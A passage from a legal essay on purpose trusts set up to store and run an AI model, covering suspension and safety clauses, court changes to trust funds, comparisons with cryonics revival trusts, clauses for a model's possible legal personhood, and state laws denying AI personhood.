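> 9. The Trustee shall stop running the Model whenever the law requires it to, and may stop at once if it reasonably believes that the Model is likely to cause serious harm.
> 10. If a smaller step, such as disconnecting the Model from the internet or restricting who may use it, would lawfully remove the danger, the Trustee shall take that step instead.
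> 11. A suspension for fear of harm ends after 90 days unless the Enforcer renews it.
> 12. The Trustee shall not offer the Model to users unless an independent engineer has certified within the past twelve months that doing so is safe.
> 13. During any suspension, the Trustee shall continue to store the Original Files unless the law forbids it.

The power to stop the model in paragraph 9 is useless if nobody is watching, so paragraph 12 deals with neglect. If the trustee forgets to hire an engineer, or can't find one willing to sign, the model goes into storage instead of running unsupervised. An administrative lapse could therefore shut down a harmless model, but a later trustee could start it again.

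Even with these terms, an engineer who depends on the trustee for work might sign without checking carefully, and a thief could copy the stored weights. Theft hardly matters if the model is already public. But storing a secret model capable of serious harm is dangerous, and an ordinary trust company is probably the wrong place to keep it.

### Cutting a fund that is too large

A court might also reduce the amount held in trust. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, died in August 2007 and left $12 million in trust for her Maltese dog, Trouble. In April 2008 Judge Renee Roth cut the trust to $2 million. The other $10 million went to Helmsley's charitable foundation, according to CBS News' *Leona Helmsley's Dog Loses $10 Million*. The dog's carer put her expenses at $190,000 a year, including $100,000 for security and $60,000 for his own fee.

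At that rate, $12 million would have lasted 63 years even without interest, and Trouble was already nine. The carer thought $2 million would last ten years, twice as long as Trouble was expected to live, according to The Week's *Gossip*.

The dog's own trustees requested the cut, according to The Real Deal's *Judge reduces inheritance for Helmsley's dog* (2008). Fox News describes the cut as part of a deal that also gave $6 million to two grandchildren whom Helmsley had disinherited. The case is therefore more useful as a warning that a trustee might not defend the full fund than as a precedent, since nobody seems to have argued in court that the dog needed $12 million.

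The South Dakota Legislature's *Judicial reduction of property transferred to trustee* says a court may reasonably reduce a purpose trust's property if the fund "substantially exceeds" what its purposes require. The court should first consider letting the trust operate for a reasonable time, which would give the trustee a few years of bills to show the judge.

A judge could not sensibly apply the Helmsley calculation to a model, because a model has no life expectancy. Ten years of costs for the small model come to $492,000. If the court left only that much in the trust, the money would run out after about 12 years at a 3% real return. The purpose requires enough to pay the bills indefinitely, so $1.64 million is not excessive.

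A safety margin is harder to defend. In the earlier example, reducing the risk of running out to about 5% took nearly three times the basic fund, which would be about $4.7 million for the small model. An heir could call $3 million of that a surplus. The settlor should therefore attach her calculations to the trust's terms and state that the purpose includes keeping a reserve against poor returns and expensive hardware.

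Delaware is much safer for a large fund. By 2013, Latimer's original $5,000 had grown to about $500,000, an average of roughly 5.4% a year before inflation. In the previous ten years the trustee had spent money on the graves only once, paying $13,070.50. The cemetery, which was losing money, asked the court to give it 3% of the fund each year, or about $15,000, for general maintenance. The trustee supported the request.

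Vice Chancellor Laster rejected the proposal, comparing it to using the court as "an equitable Robin Hood". The cemetery held more than 22,000 burials, and Latimer had left her money for two lots. Laster noted that the Uniform Trust Code lets courts intervene when a trust has become wasteful, but that Delaware's legislature had left out that power.

He did not need this reasoning to reach the result, because Delaware's modification statute does not cover burial trusts. The statute does cover a trust for a model, so the trustee would have a good argument that excess money alone is no reason to modify the trust. The case is also evidence that a small purpose trust can last almost 90 years and grow in value, although a fence takes much less work to maintain than a computer.

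### When the fund becomes too small

The South Dakota Legislature's *Termination of noncharitable trusts valued under one hundred fifty thousand dollars* allows a trustee to end a trust valued under $150,000 unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. The section exempts trusts for animals but not other purpose trusts. In the earlier budget, a trust that only stores files costs $16,700 a year. If such a trust shrank to $149,000, the trustee could close it without going to court, even though it had enough money for another ten years.

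The Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts* sets no fixed threshold and lets a trustee end a trust if administrative costs would defeat or substantially impair its purpose. The trustee must first notify certain beneficiaries and future owners, but need not notify the enforcer. The trustee must also distribute the money to beneficiaries, so the section may not work for a trust that has none. In either state, the settlor should exclude this power or require the enforcer's consent.

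### Changing the terms by agreement

A Delaware trust is easy to change while the settlor is alive. If she decides in 2035 that she prefers a newer model, the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) lets her change even an irrevocable trust, provided that she and all its serving fiduciaries state in writing that they consent or do not object. The change can go against the trust's original purpose. *Delaware's Modification by Consent Statute*, an article on the 2016 law that introduced this procedure, notes that the same steps can be used to end the trust.

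The Delaware General Assembly's 2025 amendments adapted the procedure to purpose trusts. No beneficiary has to consent, but every serving enforcer must agree or state that they do not object, so each member of an enforcement committee has a veto. A settlor who worries that relatives will pressure her in old age can exclude the procedure in the trust's terms. Otherwise, if she loses the ability to decide for herself, a guardian can consent for her with a court's approval.

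After the settlor's death, the trustee and enforcers can still make a settlement agreement. The Delaware Code's *Nonjudicial settlement agreements* (2025) allows agreements on the meaning of the terms, the trustee's pay or a move to another state, but an agreement made without the settlor cannot violate a material purpose of the trust. For example, the trustee and enforcers could agree on how to measure whether a compressed copy matches the original, but not that "the Model" means a cheaper one from another company.

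South Dakota's general procedure for changing a trust by agreement depends on the trust's beneficiaries, so it is little use here. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Petition to modify terms of trust*, a court can change the terms if something unexpected has happened and the change would substantially further the settlor's purposes. Only a trustee or beneficiary can apply under that section, so an enforcer who wants a change might have to persuade the trustee to apply.

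A simpler option is to give a trust protector a limited power to amend the trust. The protector could, for example, change the number of copies or the details of the tests, but could not replace the model. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 69* (2025), a protector is not a fiduciary unless the trust's terms make it one, so the settlor should expressly impose a fiduciary duty.

### If the model becomes obsolete, unusable, unlicensed or illegal

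If the original plan stops working and nobody agreed a solution in advance, a court may have to decide what happens. South Dakota gives its courts wide power to do this. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Court order where fulfillment of purposes are impossible, inexpedient, or unlawful*, a court must redirect the trust to the nearest workable purpose if the original one has become impossible, unlawful or merely "inexpedient".

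Delaware's court can act only if the purpose becomes unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or the trust would otherwise no longer serve any purpose. It must also follow any instructions the settlor left for that event. The original statute, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 248*, applied only to charitable trusts but covered purposes that had become "impossible or impractical". The current version omits those words.

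Suppose first that the model is obsolete. It still works, but free models are far better and only one person a year uses it. In Delaware the trust should continue unchanged, because it still serves its purpose. In South Dakota, someone could argue that running the model has become "inexpedient", a vague word that might cover spending $49,200 a year on one visitor. Even if the judge agreed, the nearest alternative would be to store the model and run it occasionally, not to give the money to the heirs. The settlor could decide this in advance by requiring the trustee to stop continuous service if fewer than five people use the model in ten years.

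If no available chip can run the model, emulation may still work. If that fails too, the trustee can keep the files until someone invents a way to run them. Storage is one of the trust's stated purposes, so a Delaware court would have no reason to intervene. If every copy is lost, however, the trustee can't carry out any of the duties in the sample clause. A court in either state might then direct the money to preserving the settlor's conversations or to running the most similar surviving model.

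Losing the licence for a model could do more damage than losing the chip it runs on. Meta's licences for its Llama models require the user to delete the files if Meta terminates the agreement, so the trustee might lose the right even to store them. The trustee should first check whether Meta had good grounds for terminating, and try to negotiate. If that fails, a South Dakota court could redirect the trust to a similar model with a permanent licence. In Delaware, the trustee would have to argue that the trust no longer served any purpose. The other ground for redirecting it, that its purpose has become unconstitutional, would not cover breaking a software licence.

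A settlor can avoid that argument by naming a substitute model in the terms. She might also tell the trustee to wait until any copyright in the weights expires. That copyright, if it exists, would normally last 95 years from publication for a model made by a company's employees. If the model were published in 2026, the trustee of a trust with no time limit could obtain a copy from an archive in 2122.

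If a new law banned only running the model, the trustee could still store it. A ban on possessing it would require the trustee to delete its copies wherever that law applied. If only Virginia banned the model, the trustee could move its servers to another state, but a federal ban would bind an American trustee even if the files were in Switzerland.

Delaware's statute also fits this case poorly, since an ordinary ban does not make a purpose unlawful under a constitution. The trustee could instead rely on the doctrine of deviation, which the court also discussed in *Latimer*. It allows departures from a trust's literal terms when following them is impossible or illegal, so the trustee could ask to store the model until the ban ended.

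South Dakota has two rules that seem to conflict. The South Dakota Legislature's *Termination of trust* provides that a trust ends if its purpose becomes unlawful or impossible, but the section on purpose trusts requires the court to redirect the trust instead. Courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, and the legislature passed the section on purpose trusts later, so the redirection rule should prevail. An heir would argue that the trust ends. The settlor should state that a ban on running the model does not end the trust while the trustee can lawfully store the model.

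### Who takes the remaining money?

Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Distribution of property upon termination of purpose of trust*, the terms of a purpose trust determine who receives what is left when it ends. If they name no one, the money passes under the residuary clause of the settlor's will in some cases, and otherwise to her heirs. The same rule applies to money that a court removes from an oversized fund. Unless the settlor has named somebody else, an heir therefore has a reason to argue that the trust is too large or has failed.

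In Delaware, if the trust's purpose fails, the Court of Chancery must apply the property consistently with the settlor's purposes rather than return it to her successors, unless the trust's terms direct otherwise. A settlor who names her children as the final recipients would give up this protection and give them a reason to want the purpose to fail.

A charity is a better choice, though a single charity might be tempted to challenge the trust in court if the fund held $1.64 million. If the settlor divided the remainder equally among ten charities, each would receive at most $164,000, which might not justify a long lawsuit.

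Her relatives could still try to prove that the trust was never valid, for example because she lacked the mental capacity to create it. If they succeeded, the money would normally return to her estate, whatever the trust's terms said about the remainder. In Delaware, a relative must bring such a claim within two years of her death or within 120 days after the trustee sends that relative a proper notice of the trust, whichever comes first. The trustee should send those notices promptly to shorten this period.

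The settlor can also discourage her relatives from challenging the trust by leaving them money that they lose if they do. She might leave her son $200,000 on this condition. Many states enforce such conditions, though often not against someone who had good reason to sue. Helmsley's two disinherited grandchildren had no inheritance to lose when they challenged her mental capacity, and their settlement also reimbursed their legal fees, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge Cuts $10M from Leona Helmsley's $12M Bequest to Dog*.

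## What cryonics revival trusts show

Cryonics customers face a problem similar to the settlor's. Cryonics is the practice of cooling a person's body or head to a very low temperature just after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them, though nobody has ever revived a frozen person. A frozen person is legally dead, so they cannot own property or sue, yet somebody may have to pay their bills for centuries. Sputnik reported in October 2026 that Igor Artyukhov, the scientific director of the Russian cryonics company KrioRus, counts 740 frozen people worldwide, 566 of them in the United States.

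In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) thinks American law already allows perpetual trusts for frozen remains and most likely allows them for AI companions. She wants time limits on purpose trusts and caps on the money in them.

Cryonics customers use two arrangements. A maintenance fund pays to keep the body frozen, and a revival trust saves money for the person to live on after being revived. The lawyer John Dedon puts the cost of preservation at $150,000 or less. He writes that his typical client worries about whether the rest of his money will still be there when he wakes up, not about that cost.

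### Paying to keep the body frozen

The first cryonics companies had no maintenance funds. They billed the dead person's relatives, who generally paid for a year or two and then stopped, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. Baker (1994) reports in *Cryonic Preservation of Human Bodies* that only one of thirty bodies frozen before 1973 was still frozen in 1988. Baker partly blames the rule against perpetuities, which prevented customers from setting up trusts to pay for a century or more of storage.

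The Cryonics Society of California and its commercial arm took tens of thousands of dollars from customers, then shut off the liquid nitrogen and let nine bodies decompose. They claimed to have run out of money. One of the society's clients had never been frozen. Some relatives won $928,594 in a fraud case in 1981. A yearly inspection like the one in the model trust would have revealed that a client was missing, but it could not have provided the money to refill the tanks.

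The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, an Arizona non-profit, requires full payment in advance. It charges about $200,000 to preserve a body or $80,000 for a head, and about 90% of its members pay through life insurance, according to *Rest in Freeze* (Mohammed, 2024). A large part of each payment goes into the Patient Care Trust, which Alcor created in 1997 to look after all its patients together.

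Before Alcor created the trust for its patients, it kept the money in an ordinary company account. By late 1991 the account held almost $1 million, and Alcor worried that it might lose the money in a lawsuit or be tempted to spend it in a bad year. Creating the trust took almost eight years because the patients were legally dead and could not be its beneficiaries. Alcor eventually named itself as beneficiary, acting on their behalf.

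The Patient Care Trust is therefore not a purpose trust, but its rules for choosing trustees are worth copying. All five must have arranged for Alcor to freeze them, and at least three must normally have a relative, partner or other close companion already frozen there. These requirements give the trustees a personal reason to protect the fund. Alcor can keep finding such people as long as it attracts new members, but a trust for one private model may run out of people who care about it within two generations.

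The trust's investments grew from about $5.6 million at the end of 2010 to $16.4 million at the end of 2022, partly from money added by new patients. In 2011, looking after 107 patients cost about $170,000, or roughly $1,600 each. This was 2.4% of the trust's value, somewhat more than Alcor wanted to spend.

Despite the growth, some patients had not paid enough. In 2011, Alcor's *Cryopreservation Funding and Inflation* predicted nine new cases a year, seven of them underfunded by a total of $380,000, and warned that such a shortfall might not become obvious for years. A settlor who funds a model's trust through life insurance should check every few years that the policy still covers the cost.

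### Simmons's trust for a frozen head

In *A Trust for Ted's Head* (2019), Simmons proposed using a purpose trust to protect a frozen person. The title refers to Ted Williams, a baseball player who died in 2002. According to Mohammed, one of Williams's children said he had wanted cremation, but the others produced a handwritten note with his signature that asked for freezing. Alcor froze him, and people later alleged that it had mistreated his remains.

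A customer like Williams has a contract with the cryonics company but cannot enforce it after death. Gerry Beyer, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2020, explains that under Simmons's trust, the trustee would sign the contract with the company and could sue if the company mishandled the body or let it thaw. The trustee would also own the body, pay for monitoring, and decide when medicine had advanced enough to attempt a revival. If the revival worked, the trustee would support the person financially, so Simmons's trust would serve as both a maintenance fund and a revival trust.

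Owning the body is the most doubtful part of the plan. Beyer notes that the law is unclear on whether a corpse is property. Alcor receives its patients as anatomical gifts and claims "full and complete custody and control" over them in its documents. According to Biostasis, a cryonics website, calling this ownership would go too far. A trustee who wanted title to the body would probably have to negotiate with Alcor for it. Ownership is much simpler for files, because a trustee can clearly own the disks that hold them.

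Simmons identified three legal obstacles:

- **The rule against perpetuities.** If a revival failed, a gift of the leftover money to someone else might take effect centuries too late. Simmons would return the money to the frozen person's own estate, which would have a right to it from the start.
- **The duration rule.** The trust would last longer than this rule allows. Simmons's only real solution was to choose a place that has abolished it.
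- **The beneficiary principle.** A dead person cannot be an identifiable beneficiary. Simmons would appoint an enforcer, which again requires a place whose law permits one.

He preferred South Dakota and the Cayman Islands because their laws remove all three obstacles and let a purpose trust own the thing it looks after. Both also have favourable tax rules for trusts.

Simmons warned that the law of the state where the body is kept would probably govern the trust. That is a serious problem for Alcor's patients, who are in Arizona, where nobody can enforce a purpose trust for more than 90 years. Unlike a body, a model can be copied, so its trustee can easily keep a spare copy of the files in South Dakota.

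### Saving money for a revived person

Mark House, an estate lawyer who works with Alcor, had advised about 100 people who planned to be frozen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024). He required at least $500,000 for a revival trust so that fees would not drain it. That minimum is close to the $557,000 needed for a trust that only stores a model.

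House names a trust protector to decide whether a revival has happened. He was also working with Alcor on committees that would take over when the original protectors died and would regularly appoint new members. Steve LeBel, a would-be patient, planned to put $100,000 into his trust and wanted the Cryonics Institute, a Michigan company that stores bodies, to serve as trustee instead of a bank or trust company. If the institute failed, he would lose both his storage and his trustee.

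Lawyers disagree about whether the revived person who collects the money would be the same person who created the trust. House treats the revived person as legally new, partly because he believes people cannot be beneficiaries of their own trusts. That reason is weak, since Americans often create trusts that pay them an income. Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, thinks the revived person is the same person. She also thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries, so she often has it pay the client's family or the cryonics company until the client is revived.

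Whether a woman revived from cryonic preservation is the same person who set up the trust could matter a great deal. If she is, the tax authorities might argue that she never really gave the money away. If she is a new person, the trust's terms must describe her well enough for a trustee to recognise her centuries later.

Hoyt asks each client to define revival. Some want their memories intact, some would accept a clone, and others would accept a computer running a copy of their brain. Greenleaf Trust, a Michigan trust company, also describes "mind files", collections of photographs, videos and documents from which future software might recreate a person. If a client accepts this kind of revival, the claimant would be a computer program, so the trust would have the same problem as a gift to an AI model.

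Trust professionals have continued to pay attention to cryonics since 2024. Alcor's co-chief executive, James Arrowood, spoke at a conference for them in Bermuda in October 2025, according to The Royal Gazette's *Cryonics head speaks at Step conference*. By then Alcor had 1,500 members, about 100 more than Bloomberg had reported, but Arrowood still called revival an "aspirational goal".

### How a frozen body differs from a stored model

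Keeping a body frozen takes little machinery. *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026), an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, describes steel tanks in Arizona that use no electricity. Someone tops up the liquid nitrogen once a week. Running even a small model around the clock costs about $24,000 a year for the chip alone, or 15 times what Alcor spent on each patient in 2011.

A stored model can be restarted after it is switched off, but a cryonically preserved body eventually thaws and is permanently damaged if nobody refills its tank with liquid nitrogen.

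Alcor's cost per patient is low because its patients share a building, staff and trustees. Owners of models could also share costs. Suppose 100 settlors stored their models in one trust, and the trustee, enforcer and accountant together charged $60,000 a year, compared with $15,000 for a trust holding one model. Each settlor would pay $600 of that, plus $200 for storage and $1,500 for an engineer. The total of $2,300 a year would require a fund of about $77,000 per model instead of $557,000. The settlors would have to accept common rules, but for someone of ordinary means, pooling is probably the most useful idea to take from cryonics.

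Copies also make the trustee less dependent on lawsuits. Simmons wanted the trustee to be able to sue a cryonics company. The threat of a lawsuit might make the company more careful, and damages might pay for other things, but a court cannot restore a body that has thawed. If a storage company destroys a model's files, the trustee can replace them from another copy before seeking compensation.

A model is also much easier to check, because a trustee can compare the files' fingerprints and run the tests. A trustee could spend three centuries looking after a frozen body that was beyond repair from the start, because no test can establish whether the brain has kept enough information for revival. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance under ideal conditions, though these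 were guesses about a technology that does not exist.

A cryonics revival trust and a trust for an AI model can both outlive the company they depend on. Dedon (2006) suggests that a trust protector should monitor Alcor's finances and standard of care, and consider moving the body if a competitor would do better. But there are few competitors. According to *Building Biostasis Organizations to Last*, only two or three cryonics organisations have reached 50 years, and several failed within a few years. A trustee who holds a model's files can choose from many more hosting companies.

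A large fund does not solve this problem by itself. In an early 2026 newsletter quoted by Fight Aging!, Alcor called the Patient Care Trust "very healthy" but said its operations and administration had historically struggled to keep pace. The trust has some protection because it owns most of the tanks and equipment, and nearly all the shares in the company that owns the building. If Alcor closed, the trustees would need new staff but might not have to move the patients. They could also look for another organisation to take over the patients' care. The settlor of a model's trust should likewise make sure the trust, rather than the hosting company, owns whatever would be hardest to replace.

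### Giving the fund to the model if it becomes a person

A revival trust sets aside money for someone who does not legally exist yet. A settlor could include a similar term for her model: "If the law ever recognises the Model as a person, pay it the fund."

At common law, the rule against perpetuities would make this gift void. Suppose the trust begins in 2030 and the law recognises the model in 2200. Everyone alive in 2030 will probably have died by 2155, so the latest possible deadline would be 21 years later, in 2176, and the gift would miss it by 24 years. As with the earlier gift to X's oldest grandchild, the possibility of missing the deadline is enough to make the gift void from the start.

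The settlor could save the gift by adding a deadline, but a deadline like the one in Shaw's will would probably expire after about ninety years. She would not need one in South Dakota, Delaware or Cayman, where the trustee could wait until 2200 or 2900. Abolishing the rule removes only the objection about time, so she still needs to decide how the promise would work and what counts as recognition.

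*Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead* (Levenberg, 2011) considers two ways a trust could provide for a frozen person who might be revived. The trust could treat the person like a child not yet conceived, so that a court would appoint someone to protect their possible interest. But such a child cannot be a trust's only beneficiary, so someone else would also need a share. Alternatively, the trust could serve other people or purposes and end if the frozen person is revived, when the trustee would pay that person. The second design suits a purpose trust for a model, because the trust can run without any beneficiary until the law changes.

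Levenberg argues that nobody could challenge the second kind of promise before the revival happened, because a court would have no dispute to decide. This seems too optimistic. Under the common-law rule, courts judge a gift from the day it is made, so an heir who wanted the leftover money might well ask a court to strike out the promise much earlier. Delay may therefore not protect a clause that is invalid where the settlor makes it.

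Recognition may also be partial. In *Davis v Davis*, a divorce case about frozen embryos, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property but something in between. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court held that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful death law. The ruling helped parents who wanted to sue, but it did not give embryos the right to own property. Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, warns that trustees may have to deal with embryos as possible beneficiaries.

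The law could recognise an AI system for one purpose and not another in the same way. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish "fictional legal personhood", the sort of status a company has, from legal identity. The settlor must therefore say what kind of recognition she means. If she only cares whether the model can receive the money, she should ask whether it can own property. She could add these paragraphs to the sample clause:

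> 14. If a court with authority over this trust declares that the Model can own property for its own benefit, the Trustee shall from then on hold the fund for the Model as beneficiary.
> 15. In paragraph 14, the Model means only the copy or copies that the Trustee runs. If the law treats them as separate persons, they shall benefit equally.
> 16. The Trustee, the Enforcer or the trust protector may ask the court for this declaration, but none of them may decide the question.

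Paragraph 15 excludes copies of the model run by strangers. If the model has open weights, thousands of strangers may be running the same files when the law changes, and each copy might otherwise claim the fund. This problem doesn't arise with frozen people. A trustee could still reduce each share by starting more copies of its own, so the terms might also limit how many it can start.

Under paragraph 14, the trustee keeps managing the money, because a model might gain rights before it can handle a large sum safely. Alcor's trust agreement has a comparable rule. If the law begins to treat frozen patients as alive, Alcor will continue to act for them until they are conscious and able to act for themselves. A law that recognises the model as a person might also stop anyone from owning it. The trustee would then have to give up its ownership but would still manage the money.

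A court should decide about recognition because everyone else may have a conflict of interest. House has a protector decide about revival. According to Biostasis' *Fourth Asset Preservation Group meeting*, Dedon and Ralph Merkle presented a standard trust in 2010 under which Alcor would identify the revived person. Alcor might receive 1% of the fund each year, which would give it a reason and a legal right to sue if someone mismanaged the trust. But it would also have a financial reason to delay recognising a revival, because recognition would end its payments. A model's heirs or trustee could have a similar reason to delay.

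A court is also better suited to deciding whether the model can own property than whether a person has been revived. Whether the model can own property is a question of law, which judges are used to answering, while a decision about revival might require hearing from doctors about memory and identity.

### What revival trusts have actually tested

Alcor's Patient Care Trust has existed since 1997, so it is good evidence that a fund can spend almost 30 years looking after something that cannot own money or sue. It is weaker evidence that a private trust could do the same for an AI model, because such a trust would have no organisation as its beneficiary, no stream of new customers, and probably no trustees who expected to depend on the fund.

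Nobody has revived a frozen person, so no trustee has had to decide whether to pay one, and no court has had to decide whether a claimant is the person named in the trust. The revival clauses are therefore untested, and there is no experience yet to show which ones are well drafted. House's clients are evidence that people want these trusts and that lawyers will write them, but not that the trusts will pay a revived person.

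A clause promising money to a model is just as untested, but it puts less at risk. Someone who leaves $500,000 in a revival trust loses the whole benefit if the clause fails. If a court struck out paragraphs 14 to 16, the trustee would still keep running the model, as long as the settlor had stated that the rest of the trust should continue without them.

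## What the trust does and does not give the model in court

The law may never recognise the model as a person, so the promise to pay it the fund may never take effect. A settlor might reply that the model hardly needs recognition, because the trust already brings its interests before a court indirectly. The argument has three steps:

1. If the trustee stops paying for the model, a court will order it to spend the money.
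2. Somebody has the right to ask for that order.
3. The law therefore protects the model's interests.

A Delaware trustee may use a purpose trust's property only for its intended purpose, and an enforcer can sue if the trustee fails to do so. A judge would leave some decisions to the trustee. For example, the sample clause requires service only as far as the fund and technology reasonably allow, so an enforcer could not insist on an expensive chip when a cheaper one would do. But the enforcer should win against a trustee who had ample money and left the server broken for a year.

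A court can protect a purpose trust without recognizing any interests of the model it maintains. In *Latimer*, a Delaware court defended a fund for two burial lots against a cemetery that wanted some of the income, but no one infers from this that the law protects the interests of burial lots. To conclude that the law protects a model's interests, one would also have to show that the model has interests and that the trustee has a duty to serve them.

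Whether a model has interests is unsettled. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade was 25 to 30 percent. The essay adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. That assessment could change during the life of a trust meant to last for centuries, so it matters what would happen if the model turned out to have interests.

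### When the purpose works against the model

The enforcer owes a duty to the purpose the settlor wrote. Suppose that in 2060 researchers find good evidence that a flaw in the model's training causes it something like distress, and that a little more training would fix it. Paragraph 6 of the sample clause forbids the trustee from running a retrained copy unless the law forbids running the original. If the trustee retrained the model anyway, the enforcer would have to go to court to stop it.

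A duty of endless operation raises the same problem. Suppose the model regularly asks users to switch it off. This would be weak evidence of what it wants, since training can lead a model to say almost anything, but the enforcer could not act even on strong evidence. If a sympathetic trustee shut the model down, the enforcer would have to get it running again. Paragraph 9 lets the trustee stop a model that is likely to cause serious harm, but it does not cover harm to the model itself.

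A settlor who cares about the model's welfare has to make it part of the purpose. She could add:

> 17. If two independent experts chosen by the Enforcer certify that running the Model probably harms the Model, the Trustee shall stop running it and continue to store the Original Files. The experts shall review the question every five years.
> 18. If the experts certify that further training would probably remove the harm, the Trustee may run a copy that has had that training, despite paragraph 6.

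These paragraphs would give the enforcer a reason to act for the model's good. The experts might be wrong, and an heir might look for experts willing to shut the model down, but a mistaken shutdown can be undone as long as the files survive. But the settlor was free to leave both paragraphs out, and no rule of trust law would have added them.

### How an enforcer differs from a guardian

A guardian looks after a person who cannot manage alone, such as a young child or an adult with severe dementia. An enforcer has a quite different job, and Delaware's definition of a fiduciary, as amended in 2025, lists the two separately.

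A guardian has to serve the ward. If a treatment that once helped a man with dementia begins to hurt him, his guardian should stop it, even if his late wife left instructions that it must continue. Courts can remove a guardian who neglects the ward's welfare, and an adult ward can usually ask a court to do so. The enforcer of a purpose trust in a similar position has to follow the trust's instructions, or ask a court to change them if the law allows it.

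A guardian and a trust's enforcer also differ in whose claim they bring. If a careless driver injures a baby, the baby's guardian can sue, but the claim and the damages belong to the baby. If a trustee carelessly deletes the model's weights, the enforcer can make the trustee repay the trust, but that money never belongs to the model. If no copy of the model survives, a court might direct the money to running a different model.

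A legislature could create a guardian for AI systems, with a duty to consider what is good for them. A settlor would not create that role by calling the enforcer a "guardian" in the governing instrument. She can give the enforcer parts of the role, as paragraphs 17 and 18 do, but the enforcer's duty would still come from the terms she set.

### Is a pet the beneficiary of its own trust?

Pet trusts look like a better precedent, because an animal plainly has interests and cannot sue. Scholars disagree about the animal's legal position. Liebman (2026) argues in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that a Utah pet trust makes the animal a beneficiary with equitable title, the right to benefit from property that the trustee legally owns, so in that sense a dog can own property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, argues more cautiously that Utah treats pets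 like legal persons for one limited purpose, ensuring that money set aside for their care is spent on it.

On the other view, the animal is only the object of the trust, as a grave is. Crawford groups trusts for animals with other exceptions to the rule that a trust needs identifiable beneficiaries. The tax authorities do not let pet trusts deduct what they spend on the animal, which also fits this view.

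Both sides can quote Delaware's statute. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for care of an animal* (2006), a pet trust is valid even though it "lacks an identifiable person as beneficiary", and the trustee can own the animal, but the same section requires the trustee to provide care "for the benefit of the animal". Liebman's view fits the trustee's duty, since the trustee has to do what is good for the dog. It is less convincing about ownership, because the dog has no claim that a guardian could bring in its name. Courts have also refused to treat animals as persons in other kinds of case. According to the ABA Journal, the Colorado Supreme Court held in January 2025 that five elephants could not challenge their confinement in a zoo because an elephant is not a person.

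A model would gain little even if Liebman is right about pets. Delaware's section on animals excludes inanimate objects, so a trust for a model falls under the separate section on other purposes, which lacks the animal section's wording about benefit. The trustee of a pet trust must provide reasonable care even if its terms omit veterinary treatment, but the section on other purposes sets no comparable standard.

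Liebman also argues that animal cruelty laws give animals rights because they impose enforceable duties on people for the animals' own sake. This argument is the best support for indirect recognition. A settlor could imitate these laws by declaring that the trustee must look after the model for the model's own sake. But a Delaware settlor can change the trust's purpose during her lifetime if the trustee and enforcers agree, and nobody has to represent the model. It is hard to call the model's protection a right if she can cancel it without a hearing.

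### Could a devoted user go to court?

Suppose a man has talked to the settlor's model every week for ten years. The enforcer dies, the server fails, and the trustee does nothing. Under Delaware's 2025 amendments, the man can petition the Court of Chancery if he has an interest in the trust's declared purpose "other than a general public interest".

The statute does not define that interest. American courts face a similar question when someone other than the attorney general sues over a charity, and they sometimes allow the suit if that person belongs to a small, identifiable group that the charity serves. By analogy, the man's case would be strong if Schedule 2 of the sample clause gave him access to the model. It would be weaker if the model were open to the whole internet, though ten years of saved conversations would help distinguish him from a curious stranger.

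Even if he qualifies, he can ask only for a change of enforcer, so he cannot demand that the trustee repair the server unless the court appoints him enforcer. A settlor who wants to rule out such petitions should say so expressly. A clause that gives only the enforcer standing to enforce the trust might not be enough, because asking for a new enforcer is arguably different from enforcing the trust.

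The test also depends on the trust's purpose rather than the model's welfare, whereas someone petitioning over a Delaware pet trust needs an interest in the animal's welfare. Another user might believe that the model suffers whenever it runs, and want an enforcer who will have it switched off. Even if she is sincere, she is asking the court to defeat the declared purpose, so she would probably lose unless the terms include something like paragraphs 17 and 18. The man who wants his weekly conversation back would probably succeed.

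### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have passed laws to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. At least four laws deal with the subject, and North Dakota's is often described as stricter than it is.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting the state's code |
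| Utah | 2024 | Forbids courts and other government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and ten other categories |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code |

North Dakota's original bill would have banned personhood for AI, but Liebman notes that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. Tennessee's law became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, according to *HB 849* (2025) on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The Oklahoma House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and The Regulatory Review listed others in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending in June. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was introducing another in September. Neither Delaware nor South Dakota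 is on any of these lists.

A trust that names no AI as owner or beneficiary should be safe from all four laws, because the trustee owns the model and the money, and the enforcer brings any lawsuit. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is in a chapter on who can be a party to a lawsuit, and the model is not a party. It would be very odd to read Idaho's ban as forbidding a trust to maintain a model, because the ban also covers inanimate objects and would then forbid a trust to maintain a headstone. A company could also run the model for the trustee, since Idaho's law expressly does not affect the legal status of companies.

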